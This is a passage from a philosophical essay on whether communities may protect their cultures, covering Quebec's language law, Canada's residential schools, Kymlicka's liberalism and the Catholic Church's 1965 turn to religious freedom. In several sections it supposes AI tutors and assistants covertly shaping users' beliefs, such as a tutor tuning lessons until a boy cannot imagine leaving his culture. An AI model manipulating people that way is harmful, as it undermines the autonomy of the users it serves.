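A community could make similar rules about AI. The mountain valley whose children learn from a foreign company's tutor could require every tutor in its schools to teach in the valley's language and spend time on its history and hymns, so that people will still want to sing the hymns in fifty years. Taylor's argument would support those requirements, but not a ban on adults asking an AI system whether the man who supposedly wrote the hymns ever existed, because that would violate free speech.

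But a law can preserve a language without dictating what its speakers believe. Under Bill 101, Quebecers have continued to change their minds about God and marriage while speaking French. A religious community that wanted the same security would have to protect beliefs, and this would soon conflict with the rights that Taylor says a society must never infringe. His defense is therefore weakest for the communities that have the most to fear from a long period of questioning.

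Taylor denies that liberalism is neutral ground on which all cultures can meet. He argues that its separation of politics from religion grew out of Christianity and that mainstream Islam doesn't accept it. He calls liberalism "a fighting creed" and says liberals must sometimes insist on their own rules, as they did when the novelist Salman Rushdie faced calls for his murder. By the same reasoning, anyone who organized a long reflection around free criticism would have to defend that rule on its merits, since a believer could fairly deny that it was neutral.

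### Habermas: a culture is not an endangered species

Habermas, replying to Taylor in Taylor and colleagues' volume, denies that liberals need a second kind of liberalism to take cultures seriously. In a democracy, the people who obey the laws must also be able to see themselves as their authors. Lawyers cannot work out on their own what equal rights require for women or minorities, because members of those groups have to explain in public which differences matter. Rights that citizens reach this way will already take account of culture, and will include the right to associate freely and the right to keep up a minority culture alongside the majority's without discrimination. But these rights all belong to individuals, and none guarantees that a culture will exist in a hundred years.

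Habermas also thinks that nobody should try to guarantee a culture's survival. He argues that a culture can't be preserved the way conservationists preserve a species, because it continues only if people who grew up in it become convinced that it is worth carrying on and make something of it themselves. The state can give them the chance to do this, but it can't do it for them. A guarantee of survival would take away the members' freedom "to say yes or no," which they need in order to make the heritage their own. He doesn't object to laws against forced assimilation, which protect the same freedom.

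He adds that in modern societies, where people know that others live differently and that their own customs are open to question, a tradition can last only if it accepts criticism and lets the young learn from other traditions or leave. He thinks cultures get the strength to change from critics, people who leave and contact with strangers. The prediction that closed traditions won't last looks too strong, since some strict religious communities have kept most of their children while discouraging questions, but the argument against guarantees doesn't depend on it.

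That argument works well for a religion but less well for a language. Someone who professes a faith only because the state has closed off every alternative has hardly been convinced. But nobody had persuaded the immigrant parents of 1970 against French. Each family did what seemed best for its own children, and together they were turning Montreal's schools toward English, whether or not any of them wanted that. Nobody had asked them about French culture, so their choices weren't a rejection of it.

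Bill 101 also guarantees much less than Habermas's comparison suggests. People who went through the French schools can speak English at home, study at an English university or move to Toronto. And Habermas accepts that a state has to choose an official language and a school curriculum, and that those choices always reflect a particular way of life. He could probably accept much of Bill 101 as a way of keeping French usable for citizens who want to live in it. He disagrees with Taylor's reason for the law, which is to make sure that those citizens' descendants will also want to live in French.

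### Appiah: the daughter and her descendants

The philosopher K. Anthony Appiah, in his essay for Taylor and colleagues' volume, asks what that aim would mean for the descendants. He agrees with Taylor that a state may sometimes give up strict neutrality to pursue collective goals, but he does not think the indefinite survival of a culture is one of those goals.

Appiah's example is a British family of Indian origin whose daughter resists the marriage her parents have arranged. Liberals will take her side because they care about her autonomy, her ability to direct her own life. Appiah argues that if the parents may not impose their way of life on her, a generation may not impose its way of life on the next, and still less on later ones. He thinks Quebec goes too far when it makes French-speaking families educate their children in French.

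Appiah himself raises the difficulty that children don't begin with plans of their own for adults to respect. Adults have to help children develop a personality, and they can do this only by drawing on their own values. A school that taught only respect for other people's choices might produce adults with very little to choose between. So raising children to want to keep up a culture isn't wrong in itself. Every liberal society has to do this to survive beyond a generation.

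This concession makes it hard to say exactly where the imposition starts. The daughter's case is clear because she is old enough to refuse. But at six she was learning from her parents what a wife is, and she would have learned it from somebody else if they had said nothing.

An AI tutor makes the problem worse for both sides. A tutor that has every child compare religions also shapes children according to somebody's values. But a community with its own tutor could shape children far more effectively than Quebec's schools ever have. The tutor could learn which stories move a particular boy and when he begins to doubt, and adjust its lessons until he could hardly imagine leaving. At eighteen he would choose the culture, and might do so sincerely. That would come much closer than Bill 101 to the kind of guarantee of cultural survival that Habermas and Appiah fear. On Appiah's principles, a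 fair minimum would be for the tutor also to teach him enough about the outside world, and enough of its languages, to make a life there.

Appiah also has a worry about adults. Collective identities come with what he calls scripts, ideas about how a proper Catholic, woman or gay man behaves. Public recognition can replace an insulting script with a flattering one, but people who want to treat their sex or skin color as a personal matter will still find the flattering script too restrictive. An AI system that identifies its user as Catholic might offer only Catholic reasons. This would respect the tradition, in a way, and would be useful to someone who wanted to know what the Church teaches. But it would be the wrong kind of help for a woman trying to work out whether she was still a Catholic, and she might never learn that the system had chosen which reasons to show her.

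Taylor could reply that a culture's disappearance also limits later generations' choices. If nobody speaks French in Quebec in 2150, a girl born there won't be able to grow up speaking it. The same is true of every way of life that people abandon, though, and keeping them all going would mean assigning people to live them. The loss to later generations gives the present one a good reason to leave recordings, schools and money behind, but it doesn't justify deciding who must use them.

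### Waldron: pieces of many cultures

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, doubts that people need their cultures to last. In "Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative" (1992), he describes a man of Irish descent in San Francisco who learns Spanish, eats Chinese food, listens to Verdi on Japanese equipment and practices Buddhist meditation. He has plenty of options, and they come from all over the world.

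Waldron is answering Kymlicka's argument that people need a secure culture because culture makes their options meaningful. He accepts that every option needs some cultural meaning, but argues that people don't need a single culture to supply all these meanings. A child may take her heroes from the Bible, Roman myths and the Brothers Grimm without anyone having joined these into one system.

Waldron also thinks protection can defeat Kymlicka's own purpose. Suppose a community shields its rules about men's and women's work from outside influence. Its members then can't compare those rules with the alternatives, which is a large part of choosing.

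Kymlicka replied in *Multicultural Citizenship* that the man in San Francisco does belong to one culture. He reads the Grimms in English, and he encounters Verdi and meditation through the institutions of an English-speaking country that has borrowed from many cultures. This is a good answer for languages, because someone whose language is dying can't easily draw on other cultures in it. The argument does less to support a religious minority whose members already speak the majority's language.

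AI weakens Kymlicka's answer, because a system that works well in a small language can bring its speakers ideas from other cultures. A farmer could ask how the rabbis of the Talmud dealt with broken promises, or what a Confucian would do about a stubborn father, and read the answer in the only language he knows. If Waldron is right, people who combined ideas from many cultures in their own lives would lose nothing they needed, even if the mixture gradually replaced their grandparents' beliefs.

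Something might still be lost if everyone only sampled traditions. The San Franciscan's meditation teacher probably learned from monks who had done little but meditate for decades, and there would be no more such monks. An AI system could preserve the texts and explain them, but no community would be left to argue over what they required. That is a reason to regret the end of a monastery, but it doesn't justify telling a young monk that he has to stay.

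### Losing members to a better reasoner

Suppose a sect of 3,000 people has a rule that nobody works, travels or switches on a machine one day a week. On the other six days, many members talk with an AI assistant made by a foreign company. Ten years later, two-thirds of them have given up the rule. Nobody threatened them, and they can all explain why they changed their minds. If Habermas is right, the sect has lost something it cared about, but nobody has wronged it.

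Some members changed their minds because the assistant pointed out that the verse behind the ban on travel contains a copying error. The sect's scholars can check the manuscript, and if the error is there, it doesn't matter who found it or how much cleverer than the scholars the finder was. A sect that wanted protection from such arguments would be asking to keep its members ignorant.

Others had weighed the rule and concluded, for reasons the assistant gave them, that a day of shared silence was not worth the lost wages or the missed visits to a sister two towns away. Nobody can check a judgement like that against a manuscript. It depends on which considerations people have in front of them and how vividly they imagine each one, and an advocate can change it a lot without saying anything false. Courts hear both sides for this reason. If one side has a brilliant lawyer and the other has an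 elderly preacher, the lawyer's win is weaker evidence that her case was better.

The sect could ask the same system to make the best case for keeping the rule to members who had not yet heard the case against it. If it persuaded about as many of them to keep following the rule as it had persuaded others to stop, then the members' agreement depended largely on which side the assistant took, and so on how the company had trained it. If it persuaded few of them, the sect would have much less reason to complain.

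Habermas's other work supports the worry. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he distinguishes trying to reach an understanding with people from trying to produce an effect on them. Anyone who wants an understanding has to be open to correction. The preacher may answer the assistant's argument well on Tuesday, and the assistant may even concede the point. But unless the company changes the system, the assistant can make the same argument to his niece on Wednesday without mentioning his answer. A human visitor who lost the argument might have started to doubt their own position.

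Still, a gap in ability alone doesn't make persuasion wrong. Traditions have often met outsiders who reasoned better than they did. Medieval Christian theologians found in Aristotle a more powerful logic and science than their own, and some of his conclusions contradicted their faith. They studied him for generations, and Thomas Aquinas eventually used his philosophy to defend Christian doctrine. Habermas would see this as a tradition drawing strength from strangers. But the theologians were able to master what Aristotle knew. If the sect's scholars can't follow an argument well enough to find its weak points, they can only trust it or refuse to listen, and neither is much like accepting or rejecting a reason.

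The sect would be better off with its own AI system, as capable as the company's, that knew its commentaries and worked for its scholars. Members could hear both systems' cases, then discuss the matter among themselves for a few months without using either one. If they still gave up the rule, it would be hard to say that anyone had wronged the sect. But a member who couldn't follow either system's arguments would still be swayed by whichever was more persuasive, even if it was the sect's own. And a sect of 3,000 people probably couldn't build such a system, so it would likely have to get one from the same company or a competitor.

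## Indigenous peoples in Canada: forced assimilation and the objection to liberalizing

The sect's members could at least have stopped talking to the assistant. For more than a century, many Indigenous parents in Canada had no such choice about who raised their children.

### The residential schools

Churches were already running a few boarding schools for Indigenous children when the federal government began building a national system in 1883. The government paid for the schools, and Catholic, Anglican, Methodist, Presbyterian and later United Church bodies ran most of them. The last ones closed in the late 1990s. At least 150,000 children attended, according to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada's *Honouring the Truth, Reconciling for the Future* (2015). The children came from the Inuit of the Arctic, the Métis, who have both Indigenous and European ancestry, and the many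 other Indigenous peoples known as First Nations.

Officials stated the aim openly. Prime Minister John A. Macdonald told Parliament in 1883 that a child who went to school on the reserve and lived with his parents would become "a savage who can read and write." In 1920 Duncan Campbell Scott, who ran the Department of Indian Affairs, said he wanted to continue until Canada had absorbed every Indian "into the body politic." A law that year let the government compel First Nations children to attend, though many went to day schools instead.

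Staff often gave the children new names, separated brothers from sisters and punished pupils for speaking their own languages. The commission identified about 3,200 deaths, and for nearly a third of them, neither the school nor the government had recorded the child's name. In the early 1940s, pupils died at nearly five times the rate of school-age children in Canada generally. By 2015, former pupils had filed almost 38,000 claims for injuries from physical or sexual abuse. The commission called the policy "cultural genocide," which it defined as destroying the structures and practices that allow a group to continue as a group.

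On Patten's account of cultural continuity, the residential schools were about as clear a break as possible, because outsiders took over the upbringing of children to stop parents from passing on their culture. The schools also didn't liberalize their pupils, who couldn't question their teachers' religion or go home. Many spent half of each day on farm work or housework.

In 1969 Pierre Trudeau's government proposed a much gentler way to end Indigenous peoples' separate status. Its White Paper would have repealed the Indian Act, abolished Indian status and eventually ended the treaties, so that Indigenous people would have the same rights as other Canadians. The government called this equality, but Harold Cardinal, a Cree leader from Alberta, called it "a thinly disguised programme of extermination through assimilation." The government withdrew the plan within two years.

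### What the law forbids

Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) bars states from denying members of ethnic, religious and linguistic minorities the right to enjoy their culture, practice their religion or use their language "in community with the other members of their group." The right belongs to individuals, as Habermas would want, but they can exercise it only with others in their group.

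Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman from New Brunswick, filed a complaint against Canada under Article 27. She had lost her Indian status, and with it the right to live on her reserve, because she married a man who wasn't Indian. Men who married non-Indian women kept their status. In 1981 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Canada had violated Article 27, since there was nowhere else she could live as part of her community. The rule came from the federal Indian Act, although some Indigenous leaders opposed changing it. Parliament repealed the rule in 1985.

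Under Article 8 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), Indigenous peoples and individuals have a right "not to be subjected to forced assimilation or destruction of their culture." States must prevent, and provide redress for, any action that has "the aim or effect" of depriving them of their integrity as distinct peoples, or of their cultural values or ethnic identities. The article also covers taking their land, moving them by force, forced assimilation or integration, and propaganda that promotes discrimination against them. Canada voted against the declaration, but in 2021 it passed a law committing the federal government to bring Canadian law into line with it.

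The words "or effect" extend the article to policies that were not meant to harm anyone. Whether the article covers a policy then depends largely on what counts as depriving people of their values. An argument that persuades a woman to give up a belief doesn't obviously deprive her of it.

Individual rights alone would not have protected Indigenous peoples from all of this. Kymlicka's *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* (1998) describes how a state can overwhelm a people while respecting every member's civil and political rights. The state can encourage outsiders to settle on the people's land, redraw boundaries so that the people are always outvoted, and do all public business in the majority's language. Macdonald wanted to keep the Métis down with a strong hand until an "influx of settlers" had swamped them. Human rights doctrine gives the Métis little protection against this, and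 the settlers can even appeal to it, because citizens have a right to move around their own country. Kymlicka therefore wants external protections, such as reserved land, alongside individual rights.

### Liberalizing without imposing

Kymlicka values a culture as a context of choice, so his argument might seem to favor moving people from a culture that gives them few choices to one that gives them more. Knight, in *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered*, comes close to this conclusion, recommending slow and open assimilation in some cases. Public institutions would accept the minority's language at first and phase it out later, while schools prepared minority children for life in the larger society and taught the country's mixed heritage with pride. Knight sets aside the history of assimilation in North America because no government there tried it under conditions of equality. He also gives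 little weight to opposition from today's adults because, in his view, one generation is not entitled to limit the next one's prospects.

This is very far from the residential schools, but it would still aim to end a people's separate existence, which states should prevent under Article 8. Indigenous parents also have long experience with officials who thought they knew better than the parents did what the children needed.

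Kymlicka rejects assimilation even for minorities that restrict their own members' freedom. In *Multicultural Citizenship*, he writes that liberals should seek to liberalize non-liberal nations rather than dissolve them. He repeats the point in *Politics in the Vernacular* (2001), writing that the goal is for the minority to become a society of free and equal citizens in its own right.

Kymlicka thinks that a minority government that rules illiberally acts unjustly, and that liberals have "a right, and a responsibility, to speak out" (quoted in Körtvélyesi and Majtényi 2020, *Justifying supranational responses to the anti-constitutionalist challenge*). In his view, reformers inside the group should use reason and example, and outsiders should mainly support them, because reforms that come from within last longest. Outsiders may also offer incentives and press for stronger international protection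 of human rights. His example of an incentive is membership in the European Community, which former Communist countries wanted enough that the Community could push them toward liberal reforms without forcing them.

He generally rules out coercion. *Liberal Multiculturalism* (Herr, 2006) quotes him as calling the imposition of liberal principles on national minorities "a form of aggression or paternalistic colonialism." If such a minority keeps illiberal laws, the majority has to live with them, as it lives with the laws of foreign countries. He makes an exception for gross and systematic abuses such as slavery, genocide and mass torture. In less extreme cases, he would consider how severe the violations are, how widely members support the restrictions, whether dissenters can leave, and what agreements the minority has made with the state. He expects more of recent immigrants, most of whom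 chose to enter a liberal society.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good test case, a Pueblo membership rule in the United States that excludes the children of women who marry outside the group. A liberal will probably think the rule unjust, but that doesn't mean the U.S. Supreme Court should strike it down. Kymlicka points out that the Court upheld the conquest that took Indians' land, and that no Indian had ever sat on it when he was writing. He suggests that a tribe's own courts should hear such complaints first, followed by an international tribunal that could also judge whether the United States was keeping its treaties. Many Indian leaders had said they would accept outside scrutiny on those terms.

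Herr finds Kymlicka's position inconsistent. She asks why liberals who protect cultures out of respect for individual choice should protect one that denies its members choice. She adds that the larger state grants these protections, so it could presumably revoke them. Kymlicka answers that the powers of self-government never belonged to the larger state. This seems right. Someone can think that the family next door treats a daughter unfairly without having the right to intervene. But his answer addresses only who may force a change, and the strongest objection to Kymlicka is to his wish for the change itself.

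### Peetush and Turpel: a plan for sameness

Kymlicka wants nations to deal with one another like parties to a treaty. For the cover of *Multicultural Citizenship* he chose a painting of Quakers and three Indian tribes signing a treaty in 1682, as Kukathas (2002) notes in *Multiculturalism as Fairness*. Peetush replies that it is hard to treat a nation as an equal while hoping to reform it.

Peetush relies on the legal scholar Mary Ellen Turpel, who argues that Canadian governments never accepted Aboriginal cultures as different from but equal to their own. According to Turpel, officials saw them as earlier stages of the same development, and on that view there is no real difference to respect. Peetush quotes her claim that European cultures met difference with "plans of civilization, sameness, domination, and control."

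Peetush grants that Kymlicka is deeply sympathetic to Aboriginal peoples and doesn't accuse him of domination. But he thinks the program of liberalizing keeps the same picture of history, with Western liberal nations at the just end of a scale and everybody else somewhere behind them. He asks how Kymlicka would respond if First Nations told liberals to "Aboriginalize", by adopting a spiritual view of the land, before liberal views could have any legitimate place.

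His more precise complaint is that Kymlicka uses "non-liberal" and "illiberal" interchangeably, so the same words cover both the Métis' more communal and spiritual values and Saudi Arabia's oppression of women. A community that organizes its life around shared duties to the land may or may not oppress anyone, so each case has to be examined. Liberal societies oppress people too, and if progress were measured by the treatment of animals or the environment, some of them might rank well below the societies they are supposed to teach.

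Reform also doesn't have to come from liberal ideas. Hindus have challenged caste by appealing to *ahimsa*, the absence of any desire to harm, and to the equality they found in Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy. Peetush says that various Hindu communities have given up discriminatory customs and continue to live by shared Hindu ideals. He suggests thinking of cultures as overlapping circles, since they may share many norms but have different reasons for holding them. Liberals could still insist on basic human rights, but they would have to stop assuming that their own norms are correct wherever cultures differ.

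### How far Kymlicka can answer

Kymlicka's main reply is that all liberal nations were once illiberal and changed through long institutional reform, so it is "ethnocentric and ahistorical" to assume that any other culture can't do the same. He uses this argument against the philosopher Joseph Raz, who, as Kymlicka reads him, thought liberals had to choose between assimilating certain indigenous communities and accepting their illiberal ways. The argument works well against Raz but less well against Peetush, who objects that Aboriginal peoples don't want to become liberal and shouldn't have to, not that they can't. Quebecers were likewise capable of becoming English speakers, but that didn't settle whether they should.

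Kymlicka also says that societies are liberal to different degrees and that none has finished reforming, including those that recommend reform to others. For Peetush, this still places every society on a single scale from less to more liberal.

A better reply concerns who speaks for a tradition. When leaders reject human rights as foreign, Kymlicka writes, they may be protecting their own position. The members who claim those rights often want a part in deciding what the tradition requires. Lovelace was trying to return to her community, and a Canadian law kept her out. Kymlicka, following the legal scholar Denise Réaume, adds that communities sometimes turn to coercion because they have lost control of everything else. A people that can't protect its land from outsiders may try to hold itself together by controlling its own members. He doesn't think this excuses the coercion, but he tells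 majorities to check that they are respecting the minority's rights before they criticize.

Kymlicka is also less attached to Western forms than Peetush suggests. In a footnote citing Turpel's criticism of rights as a European way of talking, he says that what matters is protecting people's interests in life and liberty, and that a constitutional list of rights may not always be the best way to do it.

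That brings Peetush and Kymlicka fairly close. Peetush says it would be reasonable to expect every nation to meet a minimum of human rights, and objects because he thinks Kymlicka wants more. Kymlicka expects liberalizing cultures to grow more secular and more alike, which Peetush reads as part of the goal. It looks more like a prediction, though one Kymlicka welcomes. If the Hindu communities are a fair guide, the prediction is too strong, and a people could give its members more freedom to question and leave while still regarding the land as kin. But if Kymlicka is right about what usually happens, Turpel's worry remains even when the reformers are patient and polite.

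Peetush objects that if a community only has to permit dissent, liberals are protecting it out of tolerance, and the defense no longer rests on Kymlicka's argument from individual choice. Kymlicka may have to accept this. Tolerance is a respectable liberal value, and it protects First Nations more securely than an argument that depends on how much choice they offer.

### An AI system for reviewing a nation's rules

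Suppose a First Nation of 5,000 people holds its land in common, and no member may sell any of it. An all-male council decides who may build, hunt or cut timber, and where. The federal government offers the nation an AI system to help its members review these rules.

If members can use the system or ignore it, the offer looks most like speaking out. The system might even help them criticize the council on their own terms. It might search the federal archives and find that officials introduced the all-male council in the 1880s and that women had a say before then. Members could check the documents and ask their elders. If they then admitted women to the council, they would be restoring a practice of their own.

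But when a human critic gives an opinion, people usually know whose it is. An assistant can bring the same opinion into thousands of private conversations without anyone recognizing it as an opinion. Suppose a member asks whether families should be able to sell their lots. The assistant lists easier mortgages and greater independence on one side and "cultural attachment to the land" on the other. Everything on the list may be true, but it treats the land as an asset that some people are fond of, and the member's grandmother would reject that description. An assistant that began from her view might first ask what the nation owes the river. Peetush's objection applies to this list even if every member consulted the assistant freely.

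How much the nation's members use an AI assistant also matters. Macdonald's settlers could swamp the Métis without violating anyone's individual rights. Similarly, if the nation's members came to spend more time discussing their affairs with an assistant from Toronto than with one another, outsiders could dominate the debate without moving to its territory.

Suppose the government offers money to any nation that completes the review. Whether this incentive is acceptable depends on whether the nation already had a claim to the money. Poland had no prior claim to join the European Community, so the Community could set conditions without withholding anything it owed. But a First Nation may have a claim under a treaty, or because the government took land that used to support the nation. If the money is for a water plant that the government promised years ago, the government is threatening to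 keep breaking that promise unless the nation completes the review.

The review would be an imposition if Parliament made it a condition of self-government. It could also become one without any pressure on the members, if the government used the system to predict what they would want after years of careful thought, found that they would want to sell their lots, and changed the law accordingly. Under the UN declaration, states must seek a people's free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws that may affect them. Even an accurate forecast that people would consent doesn't meet that requirement, because it gives them no chance to exercise what Habermas called the freedom to say yes or no.

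Peetush's question about Aboriginalizing suggests also checking whether the government has to go through a review. The system could ask federal officials the nation's questions, such as why a company may own a valley and what it owes the animals that live there. If the officials had to answer, and their answers could change federal land law, the exchange would start to resemble the treaty in Kymlicka's painting. If only the First Nation's rules were open to revision, Turpel would have good reason to call the process another plan for sameness.

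The nation could avoid many of these problems by choosing and running the system itself, much as Kymlicka would have a tribe's own courts hear complaints first. But then the council of men would decide which questions the system could raise about the council itself. Under Kymlicka's rule against internal restrictions, the council could turn down the government's review on the nation's behalf, but it couldn't stop a woman from asking an AI system on her own phone why her brother has a say over the land and she doesn't.

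## The Catholic Church and religious freedom in 1965: how a tradition justifies a reversal

In 1864 Pope Pius IX condemned the idea that everyone has a right to liberty of conscience and worship. In 1965 the Catholic bishops at the Second Vatican Council declared that everyone has a right to religious freedom. Like the Hindu reformers whom Peetush describes, they appealed to their own tradition. Their case is easier to examine because the Church put both positions in writing and the people who argued over them recorded their reasons at length.

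### What the popes condemned

In *Quanta Cura*, a letter to the world's bishops (in English, EWTN's *Condemning Current Errors*), Pius IX attacked two claims in particular. One was that a society is best off when its government punishes offenses against the Catholic religion only as far as public peace requires. The other was that "liberty of conscience and worship is each man's personal right," which his predecessor Gregory XVI had called an "insanity."

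With the letter, Pius IX sent out *The Syllabus of Errors*, a list of eighty claims he condemned as errors. Near the top is the claim that human reason can judge good and evil without reference to God. Further down are the claims that people may profess whatever religion they judge true by reason, that Catholicism should no longer be the only religion of the state, and that the pope should come to terms with liberalism and modern civilization.

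Catholics soon looked for less strict ways to read the list. Félix Dupanloup, the bishop of Orléans, popularized a distinction between the "thesis," or what a fully Catholic society should do, and the "hypothesis," or what the Church could accept elsewhere. In *Immortale Dei* (1885), Leo XIII allowed rulers to tolerate other religions for the sake of some great good and insisted that nobody be forced to become a Catholic. The church historian Philip Schaff called this letter a "mild interpretation" of the Syllabus.

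But toleration is weaker than a right. If one king tolerates Protestants, they have no claim against a successor who doesn't. The distinction also let Catholics ask for freedom where they were a minority while denying it to others where they were the majority. In Spain, a 1945 law protected private worship but allowed no public ceremonies except Catholic ones. Cardinal Alfredo Ottaviani, a senior official in the Vatican office that guarded doctrine, openly defended the double standard in 1953, arguing that truth and error don't deserve the same treatment.

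### Murray's argument and the council

John Courtney Murray, an American Jesuit, argued in the 1940s and 1950s that the popes' condemnations of religious freedom were narrower than they seemed. The European liberals the popes opposed usually combined freedom of conscience with the beliefs that human reason answers to no higher authority and that the state has authority over the Church. Americans had never accepted that combination. Murray called the religion clauses of the First Amendment "articles of peace." A Catholic did not have to agree that one religion is as good as another to support them as a way for people to live together.

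Murray also distinguished society from the state. Society includes families, churches and schools, and it has duties toward God. The state is one part of society, with the limited job of keeping public order, and that job does not equip officials to identify the true religion. Murray thought Leo XIII had pictured the ruler as a father looking after a largely uneducated people. If so, the older teaching had depended partly on an assumption about governments and citizens that no longer held.

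In 1955 Murray's Jesuit superiors in Rome refused to let him publish another article on the subject and advised him to stop writing about it, which he did. Nobody invited him to the council when it opened in 1962, but Cardinal Francis Spellman of New York brought him in as an expert the next year.

*Declaration on Religious Liberty* (Murray and Graham, 1966) dates the first draft to November 19, 1963, when the Vatican's office for Christian unity presented it to the bishops. Murray became the main writer of the third and fourth drafts. Ottaviani, the French archbishop Marcel Lefebvre and many Spanish and Italian bishops objected that error has no rights and that earlier popes had already settled the question. On November 19, 1964, the council's leaders postponed a vote, and hundreds of bishops unsuccessfully petitioned the pope to let it go ahead.

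Some of the most effective support came from bishops who lived under communism. Josef Beran, the archbishop of Prague, had been a prisoner of both the Nazis and the communists. He told the council in September 1965 that the Church in his country seemed to be suffering for its past sins against freedom of conscience, including the burning of the reformer Jan Hus and the forced conversions of the seventeenth century. The next day the bishops voted 1,997 to 224 to accept the draft as a basis for the final text.

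They still changed it. Several French bishops and the Polish archbishop Karol Wojtyła, later Pope John Paul II, thought Murray's argument relied too much on constitutional law and wanted to base the right on each person's duty to seek the truth. Murray was ill for part of that autumn, and the final version leans toward their view. The bishops approved it by 2,308 votes to 70, according to Wikipedia's article *Dignitatis humanae*.

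The Second Vatican Council's *Dignitatis Humanae* (1965) opens by observing that people increasingly demand to act on their own judgement. It then declares that no one may force people to act against their beliefs in religious matters, or stop them from acting on those beliefs in private or in public, within the limits of public order. The Council also kept everyone's duty to seek the truth, especially about God and the Church, and to hold on to it once they find it, but said that this duty binds people through their conscience. People who neglect this duty still have the right not to be coerced. A Catholic may therefore believe that his neighbor is wrong about religion, and even at fault for being wrong, and still insist that the police leave the neighbor alone.

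The bishops wrote that they were leaving the traditional teaching about what people and societies owe to the true religion untouched. A Catholic in 1966 was supposed to believe almost everything that a Catholic in 1864 had believed, but the Church had changed its teaching on what a government may do to someone who stops believing.

### Newman's seven notes

John Henry Newman wrote *An Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine* in 1845, while he was leaving the Church of England for Rome. He needed to explain why Catholics of his day held doctrines that the first Christians had never stated. He argued that an idea develops as people live with it and debate it, and he proposed seven signs, which he later called "notes," for telling genuine development from corruption. Catholics treat him as an authority on this subject, and in 2025 Pope Leo XIV named him a Doctor of the Church, a title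 for its most important teachers.

The first note is preservation of type, which means keeping the same general form while growing, as a chick does when it becomes an adult bird. Newman looked for the Church's type in outsiders' descriptions of it. A Spanish Protestant in 1950 might have described an institution backed by the police, and the declaration would have looked to him like a change of type. A Roman official in the year 200 would have described a Church without that backing.

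Continuity of principles is harder to judge because the Church had more than one relevant principle. Theologians had taught since antiquity that faith has to be free, so Thomas Aquinas held that nobody should force Jews or pagans to believe. But he also held that rulers could compel heretics to keep the promise they had made when they accepted the faith. In 1965 the bishops extended the rule about Jews and pagans to everyone and abandoned the view that the state could enforce that promise.

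Newman's third note is the power of assimilation, by which he meant that a living tradition takes in outside material and makes it part of itself, as an animal does with food. This is the opposite of how the word is used about minorities, who are the ones absorbed. Early Christians had assimilated Greek philosophy in Newman's sense. The council took in human rights and constitutional government, gave them a religious foundation, and left out the idea that all religions are equally true, but its critics think that liberalism absorbed Catholicism instead.

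Newman used "logical sequence" to mean that people can see afterward how a doctrine follows from earlier ones, even if nobody reasoned it out in advance. If faith must be free, it follows that force can't produce it. To conclude that a government may not ban a Protestant procession, one needs a further premise about the limits of government, and Murray drew his largely from the experience of modern states.

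The fifth note, early anticipation of later teaching, is easy to satisfy. Around 212, the Christian writer Tertullian told a Roman governor that people have a human right to worship as they think best. In 1937, Pius XI defended the believer's right to profess his faith against the Nazi government. But around 400, Augustine came to support imperial penalties against the Donatists, a rival Christian movement in North Africa, and his position anticipates Pius IX's just as well. An AI system searching everything Christians have written would find early hints of nearly any doctrine, so this note would prove less as the search became more thorough.

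The declaration does worst on the sixth note, conservative action upon its past. Newman wrote that a true development "corroborates, not corrects" what came before. If the right that the bishops declared is the one that Pius IX condemned, they corrected him. Newman had suggested an answer in 1875, in an open letter to the Duke of Norfolk. He argued that the popes had attacked a false idea of conscience, the supposed right to follow one's own will and ignore God, and that real conscience has rights because it has duties. The bishops' reasoning is close to this. But Newman's distinction doesn't reconcile the declaration with Pius's condemnation of the view that a government should punish offenses against the Catholic religion only when public peace requires it.

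The last note, chronic vigor, means staying healthy for a long time. Newman thought that corruptions soon die or decay. No pope has withdrawn the declaration, and John Paul II relied on its principles in his dealings with communist Poland. Over the same period, churchgoing collapsed in Quebec and much of Europe while the Church grew quickly in Africa, mostly for reasons that have little to do with the declaration. Sixty years is also a short time by Newman's standards.

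Anyone who accepts Murray's account of what the popes were condemning can conclude that the declaration passes all seven of Newman's notes, but anyone who rejects that account will probably conclude that it fails the sixth. Newman didn't expect the notes alone to decide hard cases, and thought the Church needed an infallible authority for that. But on religious freedom, Catholics could find high authority on both sides.

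### Continuity, reversal or betrayal

Pope Benedict XVI told Vatican officials in December 2005 that the council had combined continuity and discontinuity at different levels. He said the principles had stayed the same, but how they applied could change as the kind of state changed. This is roughly Murray's position, and it is now the usual one among Catholics who defend the declaration.

Thomas Pink, a philosopher at King's College London, argues for a much stricter continuity. On his reading, governments never had authority of their own to coerce people in religious matters. They acted as agents of the Church, which does have authority over the baptized. In 1965 the Church stopped using them as agents but did not deny that it had once been entitled to do so. This reading removes the contradiction, but it implies that the Church could in principle ask for the state's help again. Few Catholics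 who welcomed the declaration thought the change was so limited.

Others say the Church reversed itself. The French theologian Yves Congar, who worked on the drafts, admitted that the declaration was almost the opposite of some propositions Catholics had to accept after the Syllabus. In *A Church That Can and Cannot Change* (2005), the American judge and historian John Noonan compared the change with the Church's earlier changes on slavery and lending at interest. He thought the Church had learned from experience that it had been wrong.

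Traditionalists agree with Noonan that the two teachings conflict, but they conclude that the council was wrong. Lefebvre founded the Society of St. Pius X in 1970 to keep up the older worship and teaching. In a June 2026 open letter to the pope and the cardinals, its leaders restated their position and complained that many people now treat tradition as "an outdated reality, subject to perpetual development" (Arocho Esteves, *SSPX doubles down on defiance of Vatican II in open letter*, 2026). On July 1 the Society consecrated four bishops without the pope's consent. The next day the Vatican excommunicated the Society's bishops and priests and declared that the group had broken with the Church (Associated Press, *Vatican excommunicates schismatic bishops and priests, and warns their followers*, 2026).

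The traditionalists have a serious argument. If a series of popes could be wrong about religious freedom, a council could be too, and a Catholic has no obvious reason to trust the later teaching over the earlier one. Murray saw this difficulty. He wrote in 1966 that the bishops who opposed the declaration to the end had objected less to religious freedom than to the idea that doctrine develops, and he left theologians to explain how the Church had moved from the Syllabus to the declaration.

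The events of 2026 also show the limits of the right to religious freedom. The right Lefebvre voted against protects his followers from the state, so no government will close their seminary. It does not entitle them to remain in the Church on their own terms, and the Vatican can tell the Society's priests that they no longer belong.

### MacIntyre: learning from a rival

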